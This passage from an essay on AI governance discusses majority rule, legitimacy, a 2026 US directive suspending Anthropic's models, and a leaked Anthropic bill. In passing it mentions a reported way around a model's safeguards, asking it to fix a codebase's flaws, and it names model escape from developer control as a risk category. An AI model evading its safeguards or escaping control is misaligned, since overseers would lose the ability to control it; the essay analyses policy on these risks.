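The capacity example shows when this is good advice. Suppose capacity alone would avert the loss only half the time. For the pessimist, who puts the chance of danger at 30%, it is worth 29 units after its cost of 1. Suppose that T, including the capacity it needs, would cost 11 and avert the loss every time, which makes it worth 49 to her. If a capacity-only law would rule out T, she should oppose that law only if T would otherwise have more than a 59% chance of passing. She can accept a weak law even if she thinks a strict one is possible, but she needs an honest estimate of the strict law's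 chances. Those chances have improved since Winter and Bullock wrote, because Senate negotiators are now discussing a federal power to block unsafe models.

If both voters buy the capacity, they will soon disagree about using it. Adding T would cost a further 10 units and avert the other half of the loss, so it is worth adding at any probability above 10%. The pessimist's estimate is already above 10%, so the pessimist wants T at once, while the optimist would need evidence that raised her estimate tenfold.

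## Who may decide when the arguments leave several options open?

Even if the optimist and the pessimist both vote to hire engineers who test frontier models, somebody has to decide whether those engineers may block a release. Comparing the options ruled out N but left R, T and P, and better evidence may come too late to help us choose among them. On the procedural view, a decision can bind even people who think it mistaken if the right people made it in the right way. For example, a flat owner who votes against a new roof still owes her share of the cost if the residents held a fair vote.

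### Why a losing voter might obey

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends this answer in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He begins with what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Frontier AI fits this description well because a dangerous model would threaten all the parties, so the legislature can't give T to those that like it and N to the liberty party.

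If T wins the vote and an executive ignores it because she is sure N is better, she treats her judgment as worth more than that of her opponents, who are just as sure of their view. This is true even if she is right about N. Waldron thinks majority voting respects people by giving each person's opinion the most weight it can have while everyone's counts equally. A coin toss would also treat people equally, but it would give their opinions no weight. The losers of a vote can still disagree with the result and start campaigning for repeal immediately.

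In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always gives a result (if sometimes a tie), and lets a single voter break a tie by changing her mind. A unanimity rule fails the second condition because it favours the baseline.

Majority voting gives the invented legislature a definite answer. If the four parties have equal numbers of seats, T beats each of N, R and P by three parties to one. T also wins if the seats are divided unequally, unless the liberty party or the party devoted to future generations holds at least half of them.

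In other legislatures, there may be no option that wins a majority against each of the others. Suppose three parties of equal size rank the options R-T-P, T-P-R and P-R-T. The third would like a ban but thinks weak tests are worse than none, because they reassure people. One majority then prefers R to T, another prefers T to P, and another prefers P to R, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Waldron's argument gives a losing party less reason to accept a result that the chair could have reversed by changing that order.

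Real institutions also give people unequal weight. Wyoming and California each elect two US senators, although California has almost 70 times as many people. A neutral vote can't settle objections to this, because people would first have to agree on how to hold that vote. Waldron's argument therefore supports an act of Congress less strongly than it would support the result of an equal vote, but much more strongly than it supports a decision by one company or official.

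### What rulers owe the people they coerce

Bernard Williams, who rejected Gewirth's attempt to derive rights from agency, still thought that anyone who claims authority over others owes them a justification. In *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, published posthumously in 2005, he argues that politics must first secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A gang that terrorises a town is an example of the problem states are supposed to solve. A state that claims to be different from the gang has to offer each person it coerces some justification of its power. Williams calls this requirement the Basic Legitimation Demand.

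This asks for less than public justification does, because the state doesn't have to show that each law is acceptable to everyone. The liberty party can lose the vote on T and still understand why the legislature may pass laws the party dislikes. Williams points out that announcing a political decision means telling the losers that they have lost, not that they were wrong.

Whether a justification makes sense depends on the time and place. Many subjects of medieval kings accepted divine right, but hardly any American would accept it from a president. Williams also discounts acceptance produced by the rulers' own power, so a government can't justify itself by citing beliefs its propaganda created.

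His demand applies to both too little and too much government. A state that could do nothing about a model that threatened its citizens' lives would fail at its most basic task. If it stopped the model by methods it refused to explain, it would give the people who had to obey no reason to do so except its power.

### Having authority and seeming to have it

Whether a body has the right to decide is a separate question from whether the public believes it does. Abiri (2026) studies the belief in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, where he defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that someone exercises it rightfully. He also calls this belief "recognition", the term used here so that "legitimacy" can keep its earlier meaning of a right to decide.

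Good performance doesn't automatically bring recognition. Abiri observes that social media companies gave far more people a chance to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few firms should set the rules for speech. He expects the same to happen with AI systems that work well but answer to nobody the public trusts, and he proposes three principles to prevent it.

Integration means making the rules through institutions that people already expect to make binding rules, such as a legislature or an agency that consults the public. Familiarity means publishing the rules and the reasons for them in plain language and in forms that people in that country know, and announcing changes in advance. Contestation means letting people have a decision reviewed impartially, with a deadline for the review and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

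Abiri writes mainly about the power of AI systems and the companies behind them, but his principles apply equally well to the officials who regulate those companies. Some of his own evidence shows that the principles don't prove anyone has a right to rule. He cites a finding that censors could use as easily as reformers. In research in China, Fu, Xu and Zhang found that merely putting a policy into legal form made respondents think it more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the law offered no rights or independent courts.

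Public recognition of a body's right to rule matters even to someone who cares only about whether it has that right, because people obey more willingly when they think a decision is legitimate. A testing body that has to fight every developer in court will test fewer models. Publishing reasons and allowing appeals help with both the right to rule and its recognition, because they let people find out whether their trust is deserved.

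### The June 2026 directive

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use this process to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorised a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

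Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national in any country, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that this revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government had published nothing that outsiders could use to check its account.

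The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence to export the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg published the text on June 16. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal grounds. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from all countries. Commerce didn't explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

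The Harvard Law Review essay also casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question is an export at all. Under the rules, an export to a foreigner inside the United States requires a "release" of technology, and a user who types a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could respond that foreign companies copy models by collecting huge numbers of their answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct that too. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23.

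Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the danger that they would reach the wrong hands. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to security terms, and Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The public could learn from these statements that the risk had become acceptable, but not how large it had been or how much risk is acceptable.

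### Voluntary in name

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

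In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that this is a licensing system, even though no single step created it. Officials set the standard a model must meet, help choose who gets early access, and influence when everyone else gets access. A company that considers refusing has also seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from a different political starting point.

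"De facto licensing" is a fair description of a system in which companies expect to need approval, even if nobody can say exactly what would happen to one that refused. The order expressly disclaims licensing, but the disclaimer covers only that section, and Commerce acted under export law. For 18 days Anthropic needed an actual licence to serve foreign customers. OpenAI agreed to the request, but whether it acted freely is harder to prove, since it might have accepted a short delay anyway.

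A system of this kind might have been lawful and sensible if Congress had created it. Just Security argues that a mandatory permit scheme needs statutory authority, and that the June order doesn't invoke any. A defender could reply that voters elected the president and that Congress passed the export laws. That is reasonable if those laws cover what Commerce did, but the Harvard essay gives good reason to doubt it. Waldron's argument supports obeying what the legislature decided, so it can't justify an official stretching a law to cover a question Congress never voted on.

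Conner's article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The secrecy makes its legitimacy difficult to judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* voices the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic for restricting the military's use of Claude. An outsider who has seen no evidence of the danger can neither confirm nor rule out this motive.

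The directive is close to option E from the invented legislature, under which officials block models without publishing their reasons. For a similar reason, it fails to meet Williams's demand. A foreign engineer who lost access to her own employer's model learned that the government had the power to cut her off, but very little about why it was entitled to do so.

### A bill written by a developer

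In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process set out in a statute. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, much as in SB 53. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report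 any imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, who wrote *Radical Optionality* with Winter, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so once the bill had overridden state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter.

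The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. This omission may matter less than it appears to, because Commerce has to prove a risk of catastrophe to win. The word "imminent" seems a more serious problem, because a model that might help someone build a weapon next year could be very dangerous without meeting that test.

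Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz answers that people who circulate a bill are telling legislators what they would accept.

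Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026). By then he had again asked Congress to adopt his proposals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says they have been received coldly outside the company.

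### When may a company help write its own rules?

There are good reasons to listen to developers. They know more than anyone about how their models fail, and they can tell legislators which duties are impossible to carry out. Williams's demand covers them too, since a company that must obey a rule is owed an explanation and a chance to respond. After June, Anthropic had a legitimate complaint that the government could shut down its product by letter.

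The bill dealt with that complaint thoroughly by requiring a judge to hear the case before any block and Commerce to give detailed reasons. But it protects developers from a careless government much better than it protects the public from a careless developer. One would expect this from a company that had just been harmed by careless government action, even if everyone who worked on the text was sincere.

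The fact that a company drafted a bill doesn't show that the bill is bad. If Congress debated the text openly and passed it, Congress would be its author in the sense that matters for authority. But many choices in a draft are hard to notice, such as the word "imminent" or the absence of a power to set standards. Legislators who start from a company's text are more likely to leave these choices unchanged, and an unorganised public has no draft of its own.

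It therefore seems reasonable to let a developer propose rules if it does so publicly, others can respond before legislators commit themselves, and someone independent of the industry makes the final decision. Anthropic's draft did not meet the first condition, because it was confidential until Politico published it. Within days of publication, critics had found several problems and the company had promised to fix one, which suggests that open drafting would have worked better for everyone, perhaps including Anthropic.

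### When the majority is selfish or mistaken

A majority can follow a fair procedure and still treat a minority badly. In a 2006 essay against letting courts strike down legislation, Waldron distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights are at stake in it. The two groups often differ. Some healthy voters will oppose T because it delays medicines, and some sick voters will support it. Losing a vote isn't tyranny, but it is more worrying when the losers are also the people harmed by the result. Patients with a rare disease might be in that position if a healthy majority chose P without giving them much thought.

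Waldron's case against the courts assumes that most citizens take rights seriously and that democratic institutions work reasonably well. He accepts that it may fail where people are prejudiced against a minority. Frontier developers are a very small minority, but they have lawyers, lobbyists and access to legislators, so they need the courts' protection less than the patients do. Judges who disagree about free speech also settle the matter by majority vote.

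Voters may also know too little to decide. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority in a large group can be much more reliable than its individual voters, or much less. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether a model is dangerous, and each independently has a 51% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 74% of the time. If each has only a 49% chance, the majority will be right about 26% of the time. But if everyone relies on the same company's press release, their votes aren't independent, and the majority may be no more reliable than a single voter.

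As Estlund argues, knowing more doesn't by itself give experts authority over others. An engineer can estimate how often a test misses a dangerous model, but her training doesn't equip her to judge how many delayed cures are worth accepting to prevent one disaster. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. A sensible division leaves the factual estimates to experts and lets voters, through their representatives, decide how much risk to accept. That division is harder to make in practice because many standards mix facts with values.

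### People without a vote

Even a perfectly informed American majority can speak only for Americans. The June directive directly affected foreigners, since it ordered Anthropic to cut them off. The farmer in Chad can't vote for the officials who regulate the American models that might endanger him.

Some philosophers would give a say to everyone a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide. He concludes that everyone who *might* be affected would have to be included, which for many decisions means nearly the whole world. A narrower principle includes only those who must obey the law. For an American testing law, that might give a say to Anthropic's foreign employees but not to the farmer, who has no obligations under it.

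Under N, an American company exposes the farmer to the danger without asking him, and under P, an American legislature may delay his malaria drug without asking him. He has a complaint in both cases, so his lack of a vote doesn't favour leaving developers alone. Because Americans can't waive his complaint by voting, their legislators owe his interests at least some attention when they choose.

People not yet born can't vote, object or dismiss anyone who claims to represent them. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can't veto public bodies' decisions but can make recommendations that they must answer. A similar official could make an American agency explain how it had considered the long term. But the official would need a view of what future people are owed, and the four parties disagree about that. One commissioner might demand a ban to ensure that future people exist, while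 another, who takes a person-affecting view, might care only about the conditions inherited by whoever does exist. If the commissioner had a veto, whoever made the appointment could settle the dispute about values by choosing someone who held a particular view.

### What the remedies can repair

Publishing reasons is the easiest remedy. Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, since a description of how to break a model's safeguards would help criminals break them. But Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether officials will review their models. Officials could also publicly name the kind of harm they fear, and release the technical evidence once the developer has fixed the flaw.

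Published reasons won't help much if nobody can act on them. The June order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Abiri warns that companies and agencies can win trust by displaying procedures that change nothing. So the reviewer must be able to see the evidence and reverse the decision.

The main proposals differ in when that review takes place.

| | June directive | Anthropic's draft | Center for American Progress |
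|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Federal court, if Commerce asks | Executive branch, temporarily |
| Reasons | Confidential letter | Detailed case to the court | Mandatory disclosure |
| Challenge | Lawsuit after the block | Hearing before the block | Court review, perhaps an override by Congress |

If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, waiting for a judge could be disastrous. Blocking the model for a few days over a false alarm would also harm users and the company, but usually much less. A good compromise would let officials block the model immediately but require them to justify the block to a court within a week or two. If they failed, the block would end. If an evaluator reports a serious danger and officials do nothing, someone outside the company and the agency should be able to ask a court to make the officials explain why.

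Risse recommends expiry dates for rules that rest on disputed ideas, so that whoever wants to keep a restriction has to act. Expiry dates suit an emergency order well. They are riskier for a statute like T, because opponents could end the law just by delaying a new vote until it lapses. Requiring a vote on renewal before the expiry date would reduce this danger, but the two chambers and the president might still not agree.

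Citizens' assemblies try to solve the problem of knowledge by giving a random sample of people time, balanced evidence and a chance to question experts. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended that the country relax its ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. The recommendation got its authority from the referendum, since the other citizens hadn't chosen the 99. A sample that small also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 44 is weak evidence of what the whole public would have decided. Abiri proposes that the responsible institution either adopt an assembly's recommendations or explain why it won't. An assembly could also include people from abroad, who can't vote in American elections.

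International agreements could do more for foreigners, since their governments would take part. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes an agreement that six countries and ten companies signed on November 9. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Because more companies than countries signed it, the question about authorship of Anthropic's bill applies here too.

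Two other proposals are at an earlier stage. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposed on November 30 a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain would pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027.

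The United Nations would include Chad directly, while the G20 would include it only through the African Union. Neither gives people an equal say. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu and India have one vote each, and many of the governments that vote there never won a fair election. But officials from Chad could at least demand a reason from the countries that build frontier models, and refuse to sign if the answer was poor. Their refusal would not protect the farmer from a model that someone else released.
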